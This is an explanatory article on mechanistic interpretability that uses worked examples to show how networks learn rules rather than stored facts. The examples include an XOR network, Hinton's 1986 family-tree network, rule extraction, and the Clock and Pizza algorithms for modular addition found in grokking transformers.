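# Interpreting the Rules a Neural Network Learns as Features and Abstractions Rather Than Stored Facts

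## Facts, features and rules in a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights stay fixed once training stops.

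A network's weights can store a fact, such as which city is the capital of France, as an association that helps with only one item or a few. They can also hold a learned rule, a computation that works for many inputs, including inputs absent from training. Mechanistic interpretability research looks for such computations inside trained networks and tries to describe them in terms a person can check. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) link the field's name to generalisation, meaning success on new cases. They trace the work to the hypothesis that networks generalise by handling new inputs with computations they already use for others. Researchers pursue this work partly to control AI systems better and partly for science, since a network that outperforms experts' own tools may contain knowledge the experts lack.

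### Weights, activations and layers

The building block of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called the bias. (Training sets the bias too, so it counts among the weights.) The Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which produce a sum of 0.87. The unit then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, here still 0.87, is the unit's activation. The same weights produce different activations for different inputs.

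A layer is a row of units that process the same inputs in parallel, and its activations become the inputs of the next layer. The layers before the last one are called hidden layers. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the *Deep Feedforward Networks* chapter of *Deep Learning*, explain that they are called hidden because training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the others should do. The learning algorithm therefore has to determine how to use the hidden layers, and it uses them to compute features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as a curve at some place in a picture. Later layers combine these features into new ones.

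The nonlinearity makes extra layers useful. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without the ReLU, a single layer could compute anything that a hundred layers could.

### A network small enough to read whole

The XOR function takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 has to raise the output when x1 is 0 and lower it when x1 is 1, but a weighted sum gives x2 the same weight in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the best a purely linear model can do is output 0.5 every time.

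Their solution has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is h1 − 2·h2.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four runs show that the network is correct, and the weights are enough to show why. Both hidden units give x1 and x2 a weight of 1, so the network responds only to their sum, the number of inputs that are on, and must treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike. Unit h1 outputs this count. Unit h2 has a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 until the count exceeds 1, then outputs the excess. The network's output is the count minus twice the excess, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the count goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate to 0 at a count of 2.

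This reading also predicts the output for inputs outside the table. If both inputs are 0.5, their sum is 1, so the output is 1 even though neither input is fully on. Strictly, the weights compute a tent-shaped function of the sum. "Exactly one is on" describes that function correctly for the four inputs in the table but can fail for others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a mechanistic explanation always holds relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

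A different pair of hidden units gives the same four answers. Let g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), with g1 + g2 as the output. Each hidden unit is active in just one row of the table, g1 for (1, 0) and g2 for (0, 1). Only other inputs distinguish this network from the one that counts. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the counting network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0.

### Telling a rule from a list of answers

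A programmer could also write the four answers into a table and look them up. For a problem this small, the table is smaller than the network, with four entries against the counting network's nine weights (one of them an output bias of zero). All four cases are in the training set, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, so the example cannot test generalisation.

If there are twenty inputs and the question is still whether exactly one is on, a table needs 2^20 rows, a little over a million. The counting network needs only 67 weights in all. These include the weights for one more hidden unit, ReLU(sum − 2), which enters the output with a weight of 1 and keeps the output at zero for every count above one.

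Three tests can help show whether a trained network has learned something like the count rather than a large part of the table. The first is success on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training, because a table has no answer for a missing row. Success is weak evidence if the held-out examples closely resemble the training ones, since a table that returns the answer from the nearest row might also pass. The second test is whether the same weights serve many inputs. In the counting network, each weight on an input affects the half million cases in which that input is on, whereas changing one row of a table affects only one answer. The third test is length, because a rule has a shorter description than the list of answers it produces, here 67 numbers against a million rows. Theory also connects length with generalisation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon,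 Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research that treats learning as compression of the training data, with good generalisation where the compression succeeds.

Rules and stored facts still differ by degree. The network with g1 and g2 extends to twenty inputs if it has twenty hidden units, each active only when its own input is on and the other nineteen are off. This takes 400 weights between the inputs and the hidden units. Each unit looks like a stored fact ("if only input 7 is on, answer yes"), but all twenty follow one pattern, and the answer in every other case is "no" by default. Writing out this network takes far less space than the table but several times more than the count. The network could do well on most held-out cases and still fail when only input 7 is on, if that case never came up in training. Networks that nobody designed by hand probably do a good deal of this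 in-between computation.

### Why real networks are harder to read

Today's language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the design step by step. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, from a dozen to a hundred or so, and each block adds to them. Inside a block, attention heads carry information between positions. A head compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, turns the matches into proportions, and adds in a mix of the earlier vectors' contents in those proportions. For example, the vector for "it" can take on information from "chicken" several words back. (Many writers call the proportions attention weights, but they are activations,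 because they change with every input.) The block's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. Like the tiny network above, it has a hidden layer of units followed by a weighted sum, with 2,048 hidden units in the original model. Its weights are the same at every token position but differ from block to block. After the last block, a final step turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

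Each hidden unit in the tiny network has one plain meaning, but this seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that starts by treating a feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many units in a layer. The feature is stronger when the pattern is stronger. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender were a direction.

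A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It causes interference, because when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it also appear slightly active.

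Elhage and colleagues produced superposition on purpose by training small networks to pack five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. Rare features are seldom active together, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains how a nonlinear readout can suppress the small false signals, though it also shrinks the true ones. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the toy results carry over to large networks. Some interpretable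 features also have a more complicated shape than a single direction, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

Larger parts of a network are not easy to interpret either. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads also respond to unrelated things and that some features may be spread over several layers. The order of the units carries no information. Swapping h1 and h2 in the counting network, along with their output weights, leaves the function unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several symmetries that let many weight settings encode one function. For a layer of 2,048 hidden units, the number of equivalent orderings has almost 5,900 digits, so comparing two networks weight by weight makes no sense. Training would not usually produce whole-number weights either. Even when a small transformer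 learned addition that wraps around, as on a clock, researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight and every activation in a network. Networks are hard to interpret because they are complex.

### Probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders

Much of the work on features relies on a few tools. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what each tool can establish.

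A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they encode a given property. A probe on h1 and h2 could recover whether both inputs are on, but not which one is on when only one is, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations. When a probe succeeds, the activations encode the property, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues point to language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require.

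Ablation tests whether a network uses a part by removing or replacing it and observing what changes. With h2 set to zero, the tiny network's outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it just counts the inputs that are on, and h2 evidently matters when both are on. In a large network, knowing that a part matters shows much less reliably what it does. Hu and colleagues note that the same effect can fit several accounts of a part's role. Later parts of a model also partly compensate for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input, so the damage researchers measure depends partly on the rest of the network.

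To try to undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. These features can be easier to interpret than single neurons, but the list is not unique. Individual features may change between training runs even where the broader subspaces they occupy stay the same. The tiny network is ambiguous in a similar way, because two descriptions fit its weights exactly. Its output, h1 − 2·h2, is the count minus twice the excess. It is also (h1 − h2) − h2, which on the four inputs is "at least one is on" minus "both are on".

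### Reading activations and reading weights

Probes and sparse autoencoders work on activations, which show what a network did on a particular input, whereas the weights determine what it would do on any input. For example, the network's output on (1, 1) can be predicted from the weights, but not from knowing only that h1 was 1 and h2 was 0 on the input (0, 1). Researchers who study activations therefore run many inputs, and their conclusions depend on which inputs they choose. Reading the weights directly would avoid this dependence, which makes it attractive to split them into parameter components, simple pieces that add up to the original weights.

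An analysis can also be correct but incomplete. It may find that a certain MLP layer retrieves a fact about Paris but miss other pathways that contribute to the same answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this example to explain why it is hard to tell whether one mechanism suffices.

Simon and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many researchers assume informally that activations encode features, that layers combine these features in circuits, and that circuits implement algorithms people can understand at some level. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the weights between them, that together carry out a task. Proposed definitions vary in strictness. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) requires a translation of the network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. *From Approximation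 to Emergence* sets further requirements, including predictions that hold on new examples and claims that interventions can test.

"Feature" has no agreed definition. Researchers apply the word to single neurons, directions and parts of circuits, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans find understandable, but noted that this would exclude properties people might not understand at first, such as an important chemical structure that AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures, might discover. They instead used the term for properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

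## The family-tree network of 1986

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the weights of their XOR network by hand. Thirty years before their textbook, Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network to name people's relatives, and a person could still read much of what the weights it learned did. Earlier networks had generalised sensibly because the experimenter had given similar concepts similar patterns of activation. Geoffrey Hinton, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wanted the network to find suitable patterns itself. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used the same task to demonstrate their training method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, published in *Nature*.

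The task involves two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret, and Jennifer's husband is Charles. The Italian tree has the same shape, so everyone has a counterpart in the other family (Christopher's is Roberto).

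Each question consists of a person and one of twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew or niece. The trees contain the answers to 104 such questions. Some questions have two answers, and the network has to output both. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer.

### How the network was built and trained

The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relations, and each question turns on one unit in each group. This coding contains no information about which people are similar, so Arthur's input differs from his sister's as much as from any Italian's. The person units feed a group of six hidden units, and the relation units feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. The network has 576 connection weights in total. Each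 unit passes its weighted sum x through the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives an output between 0 and 1.

To adjust the weights, backpropagation uses the chain rule to work out how each hidden unit contributed to an error. If an output unit has activation y and should have had d, its contribution to the total error is ½(y − d)². That error changes with the unit's weighted sum at a rate of (y − d)·y(1 − y). Multiplying this rate by the activation of the hidden unit at the other end of a connection gives the effect of the connection's weight on the error. Multiplying it by the weight instead, and adding up the results over all the connections a hidden unit sends upward, gives the effect of that hidden unit's activation. The calculation then repeats one layer down.

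Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions, in 1,500 passes through the set. By the end, every correct output was above 0.8 and every other output was below 0.2. To make the weights easier to interpret, the program also shrank each one by 0.2% after every update. A weight that does little to reduce the error shrinks toward zero, so the size of each remaining weight reflects how useful it is. The shrinking also sometimes causes two units to split one function between them, each with weights half the size, because two half-size weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-size weight.

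### Nationality, generation and branch

Only one person unit is on at a time, so its six outgoing weights largely determine the activations of the six hidden units above it. Hinton could therefore read each person's code from the weights, without a probe.

The first of the six units mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the others responded similarly to each English person and their Italian counterpart. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The input did not specify nationality, generation or branch.

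None of the six units for the first person encoded that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that the relations used already determined the sex of the answer. An aunt is always a woman, for example, so knowing the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six relation units was devoted entirely to the sex of the answer. Encoding the first person's sex would have been more useful if the set had included a relation such as "spouse", which doesn't specify the answer's sex.

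The later layers have to calculate the answer from each person's code, which is much easier if the code contains something like generation. The narrow layer alone doesn't explain why the network learned such features, because six units that are each on or off can form 64 patterns, more than enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes.

The table shows how this works for the question "Who is Arthur's father?" The constraints that "father" places on nationality, generation and branch are derived from the family tree because, of the relation units, the papers identify only the one for sex.

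| Feature | Arthur | What "father" requires | The answer | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | English | same | English | 12 |
| Generation | middle | one older | oldest | 4 |
| Branch | Christopher's side | same | Christopher's side | 2 |
| Sex | not encoded | male | male | 1 (Christopher) |

The network can infer that Arthur's father is Christopher without having stored that fact. It can learn Arthur's features from other questions about him, such as who his wife and sister are, and learn how the "father" relation changes those features from questions about other people's fathers. Hinton called each step from the features of a person and a relation to a feature of the answer a micro-inference. A single unit that makes such an inference helps with many facts. His example is a unit that turns on when the first person is old and the relation is between people of the same age,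 such as "husband", and then makes an old person the expected answer.

The named features do not explain every answer. For Colin's aunts, they narrow the candidates to the English women of the middle generation, who are Margaret, Jennifer and his mother, Victoria. Family branch cannot rule out Victoria, because one aunt belongs to each side of the family, yet the trained network named only the two aunts. Something else in the weights must exclude Victoria, and neither paper identifies it. Both papers show how people are encoded, but they do not analyze the 12 central units that combine the person and the relation. Hinton read the features from the weights and inferred much of how they interact.

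### Four questions held out

Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random starting weights. One network answered all four held-out questions correctly and the other answered three. An answer counted as correct if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The *Nature* paper reports only a perfect score. Right and wrong answers were less sharply separated on the held-out questions than on the training questions.

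Seven out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people. Hinton pointed out that simple association between inputs and outputs would do badly here, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the right one. Perhaps the most telling result is that, in all four test cases displayed in the paper, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family. We would expect this if the two share a code except for nationality, but would have no reason to expect it if the network had stored a list of separate facts.

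Still, four questions make a very small test. With so few held out, the same question about the corresponding person in the other tree was almost certainly in the training set, so the network may have needed only to transfer the answer from one tree to the other. That is generalisation, but it doesn't require knowing that an aunt is a parent's sister or the wife of a parent's brother. The network also fails the length test, because it has more weights than there are questions.

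### Hinton's argument about language models

Hinton has come to describe a family fact such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer" as a three-word sentence whose last word the network predicts. The abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, given at the University of Bristol in June 2025, calls the network a tiny language model from 1985: "It did not store any sentences but it could complete sentences correctly". The abstract presents today's large language models as the network's descendants, which turn words into features and let the features interact to predict the features of the next word.

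In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Hinton contrasted neural networks with a big table of phrases, in which a program could look up "fish and" and find that "chips" often comes next. "But that's not at all how these neural nets work", he said. In his account, the meaning of "cat" is a large set of active features (animate, hairy, domestic and so on), many of which "dog" shares.

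A transformer begins by giving each token a learned vector, much as the 1986 network gave each person a code. The claim that the network learns features rather than storing facts is harder to apply to language models, because they also memorise some text word for word. It also can't be checked by looking at six units, as it could in the 1986 network. Hinton also argued to Mounk that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what someone has said, which is a much larger claim than the family trees can support.

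### Are associations between features rules?

In 1986 David Rumelhart and the psychologist James McClelland also published a network that learned the past tense of English verbs. Its input units stood for short sequences of sound features in the verb stem and connected directly to similar units for the past form, with no hidden layer between them. The network learned both "walk/walked" and "feel/felt", produced past forms for new verbs, and went through a phase of childlike errors such as "bringed". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children do not need to learn a rule for the past tense. In their view, a rule was a convenient description of the language, while the connection weights produced the past forms.

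Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, which listed many of the network's failures. The network could not represent certain words and did not master the English past tense. It could also learn rules that no human language has, which counts against it as an explanation of why languages have the rules they do. These criticisms reflect a limit on what the network could express. It could only associate sounds with sounds, whereas the regular rule adds an ending to any verb stem, whatever it sounds like.

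Pinker and Prince also distinguish three ways a rule can relate to a network. The network might carry out the rule exactly, in which case both descriptions are exact at different levels, like a computer program and a circuit diagram. The rule might only approximate what the network does, as Rumelhart and McClelland believed. Or, in between, the network's parts might have meanings, but not the ones a theorist would have written down beforehand. The family-tree network seems to belong in this middle category. Its units for generation and branch have clear meanings, but what it learned applies only to people whose input units were trained, while the ordinary definition of an aunt applies to any family.

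Pinker and Prince were asking which theory of human psychology was true. In a letter that September, they wrote that they had never claimed pattern associators could not in principle learn the past-tense rule (Pinker and Prince, 1988).

On the connectionist side, McClelland and Patterson were still defending a single system for regular and irregular verbs in 2002. One argument for such a system is that some exceptions resemble regular verbs. "Kept", "slept" and "said" end in a t or d sound, as regular past forms do. A network can use this overlap, while a rule with a separate list of exceptions leaves it unexplained. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) credit the original chapter with prompting a great deal of research.

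### Writing the rules out

In the 1990s some computer scientists took a more practical approach, trying to turn trained networks into rules and measuring how well the rules matched the networks. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik (1993) started with an expert's rough rules, such as rules about which stretches of DNA mark the start of a gene, and used a program to translate them into a network's units and weights. Training then adjusted the weights, and a second procedure translated the trained network back into rules.

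The procedure sorts a unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and discards groups that can never change whether the unit turns on. Suppose a unit has weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 5.8 on inputs A, B and C, and four more weights close to 1, and turns on when its sum exceeds 11. The averages are 6 and 1. One large weight plus all four small ones comes to 10, which is too little, while two large weights alone come to 12. The small weights therefore never matter, and the whole unit becomes a single rule:

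*If at least 2 of A, B and C are true, the unit is on.*

This is called an M-of-N rule. Ordinary if-then rules would need a line for each combination of M inputs, which means three lines for "at least 2 of 3" and 184,756 for "at least 10 of 20".

The method works well when weights fall into clear groups, when units are close to fully on or off, and when each unit keeps the meaning the expert gave it. A network trained from random weights may not meet these conditions. If twenty weights are all different, averaging them changes the unit's behaviour in some cases, and keeping them separate produces the long list again. The family-tree network does not meet the second condition, because it represents the middle generation with a half-active unit.

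Mark Craven and Shavlik (1996) avoided the problem by using only the network's inputs and outputs. Their program, TREPAN, uses the network's answers to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. Where there are too few training examples, it generates more inputs and records the network's response. Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity, the share of test cases in which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy because both can agree on a wrong answer. Because TREPAN doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, it can be applied to almost any classifier, and its user can limit the size of the tree to keep it readable.

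A small decision tree has to leave out some of the distinctions that the network makes, and a larger network usually makes more of them. Adding branches makes the tree more faithful to the network but eventually makes it too complicated to follow. The tests in the tree also have to be stated in terms of the network's inputs. For the family-tree network, a test for "middle generation" would be a list of twelve names, and the reader would have to notice what the twelve people had in common. With pixels or words as inputs, such lists become too long to interpret, even if the network represents the property with a single unit or direction.

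## The modular addition rule recovered from a network's weights

TREPAN described networks from the outside, in terms of their inputs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered a rule from the weights of a small transformer and described it in terms of features that training had produced. The transformer had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

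The transformer has one block, with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 hidden units. It represents each number by a learned vector of 128 values and has a little over 200,000 weights. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and held out the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, much as Hinton's program did in 1986.

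### Grokking

The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on several tasks of this kind.

Nanda and colleagues consistently saw grokking with other prime moduli and other network designs. It did not happen without weight decay or some other pressure toward simple solutions. With enough training data, the errors on training and held-out pairs fell together.

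This makes grokking useful for telling rules from stored facts. Researchers can compare the two in the same network, which at first stores something close to a list of answers and later learns a rule.

### How the network adds

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed around a circle so that, at frequency k, each number lies k/113 of a full turn past the one before it. The number a is then at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered has four steps.

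1. The learned vectors for a and b supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these by multiplication to get the coordinates of the angle w(a + b):
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, this is just a weighted sum of the two values from step 2.
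4. The scores for each candidate add up across the frequencies, and the highest total wins.

Wrapping around needs no separate step, because subtracting a full turn from an angle leaves it at the same point on the circle.

With a modulus of 7, the scores are easy to work out by hand. For 5 + 4 = 9, the right answer is 2. Only the frequencies k = 1, 2 and 3 are distinct, because k = 4, 5 and 6 give the same cosines.

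| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Candidate 2 differs from 9 by 7, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all three cosines equal 1. Every wrong candidate has a fairly high cosine at one frequency and low cosines at the others.

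Modulus 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, and the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours on the circle, which would score 0.998. If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues began by applying a Fourier transform to the learned vectors for the 113 numbers. The transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. Random values would have spread over all 56.

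The weights from the MLP's hidden units to the 113 scores had the same structure. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduced these weights with an error of under 0.55%. Nanda and colleagues then projected the hidden units' activations onto the ten corresponding directions. The results matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as step 2 requires, with 93% to 98% of their variance explained. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the unit's activation.

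Ablation showed that the network depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores significantly raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise. The researchers also tried keeping only the part of the hidden activations that lay along the ten directions, and the loss halved. When they kept only the other part, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

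The network therefore generalises to held-out pairs, using the same weights for all of them. It is less clear how to apply the length test, because the network has far more weights than the full addition table has entries, but the rule they implement takes only a few lines to write down.

The rule was much easier to find because wrap-around addition has an exact mathematical structure, and mathematicians have long known that Fourier analysis fits it. When the researchers saw that the weights were periodic, they could recognise a known method, write out its formula and test it on every possible input. No comparable formula exists for choosing the next word of a novel. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even for a network with only one task. This case shows that training can produce a compact rule that people can recover from the weights, but not whether they would recognise a rule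 built on unfamiliar mathematics.

### The rule forms before the memorised answers disappear

Once they knew the five key frequencies, the researchers could look for the rule in copies of the network saved during training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the rule starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread across many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them. Excluded loss rises when the network's answers to the training pairs start to depend on the rule.

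| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The rule thus formed over about 8,000 epochs in which the held-out loss barely moved. The loss then fell suddenly as the memorised answers disappeared. Weight decay probably drove both changes. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup, as we would expect if the rule gives the same answers with smaller weights.

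In 2023, Varma and colleagues developed this idea into an account of two circuits competing under weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the account correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised loses its ability to generalise when it is trained further on too little data. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops partway.

Computing restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies of the finished network, so Nanda and colleagues could not use either loss to predict when a network would grok.

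The rule can also leave traces in networks that never grok. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on addition modulo 97, with up to 30% of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. At 30%, the network got only 0.23% of held-out pairs right, worse than guessing. Swaroop then read a frequency and three phases from each unit's weights (a phase is how far a wave is shifted sideways) and used them to build a new network with clean waves instead of the irregular originals. The new network scored 95.5%. Swaroop also reconstructed a network trained only on correct answers, using a copy saved when it had just memorised them. The copy scored under 0.01% on held-out pairs, and its reconstruction scored 81%.

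Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm. However, the reconstruction succeeds partly because Swaroop already knew the answer. Swaroop added the clean wave shapes, and an untrained network of the same size built from such waves scores 98.5% with random input phases, as long as each unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. That relation between the phases was the main thing the reconstruction needed from the noisy weights. The relation is a real trace of the rule, but someone who did not already expect waves could easily have missed it.

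### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the recovered algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and asked whether networks always learn it. Adding angles requires products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). Attention can compute them because a head multiplies the contents of one vector by a proportion that depends on the input. The researchers trained one transformer with normal attention and another with constant attention, which removed this source of multiplication. Both learned addition modulo 59 and arranged the numbers on circles.

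The network with constant attention used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It averages the vectors for a and b to get the midpoint between their points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 11 + 7 all equal 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie toward 3 o'clock and the midpoint of the last lies toward 9 o'clock, so all three are on one straight line through the centre. Each sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into thin slices.

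Since the midpoint can be on either side of the centre, the network has to ignore its sign. That takes an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network also has to double the midpoint's angle, which is only half of w(a + b). The appendix to *The Clock and the Pizza* shows how absolute values can do this too, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for candidate c comes out as:

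|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks this score when a and b are far apart on the circle. If they are directly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so cannot be used to determine the sum.

Using several frequencies compensates for this, because numbers that are far apart on one circle can be close together on another. In the modulus-7 example, the first factor for 5 and 4 is 0.90 at k = 1 but 0.22 at k = 3. Over all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.75, compared with 3 for the Clock, and the best wrong answers score 0.22. In the trained network, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. The network with normal attention reached 100% with three.

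The Pizza formula also fit the network's scores better, explaining about 99% of their variance when the network was cut down to a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with different mixtures of normal and constant attention. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, while wider networks and those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and others did not arrange the numbers on circles at all.

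### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (NeurIPS, 2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The earlier results had seemed to show that even a simple task has several unrelated solutions.

The starting point is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number on both lists is 10. The method works because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor.

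A prime such as 113 cannot be split up in this way, but 113 is one more than 14 × 8, so at frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are next to each other on the circle. A hidden unit that responds most strongly when the answer is 20 will respond almost as strongly to 12 and 28, and slightly less to 4 and 36. It roughly picks out the numbers that have a particular remainder when divided by 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Other frequencies produce other sets, and only the right answer fits well at every frequency. At frequency 35, for example, 28 is almost directly opposite 20.

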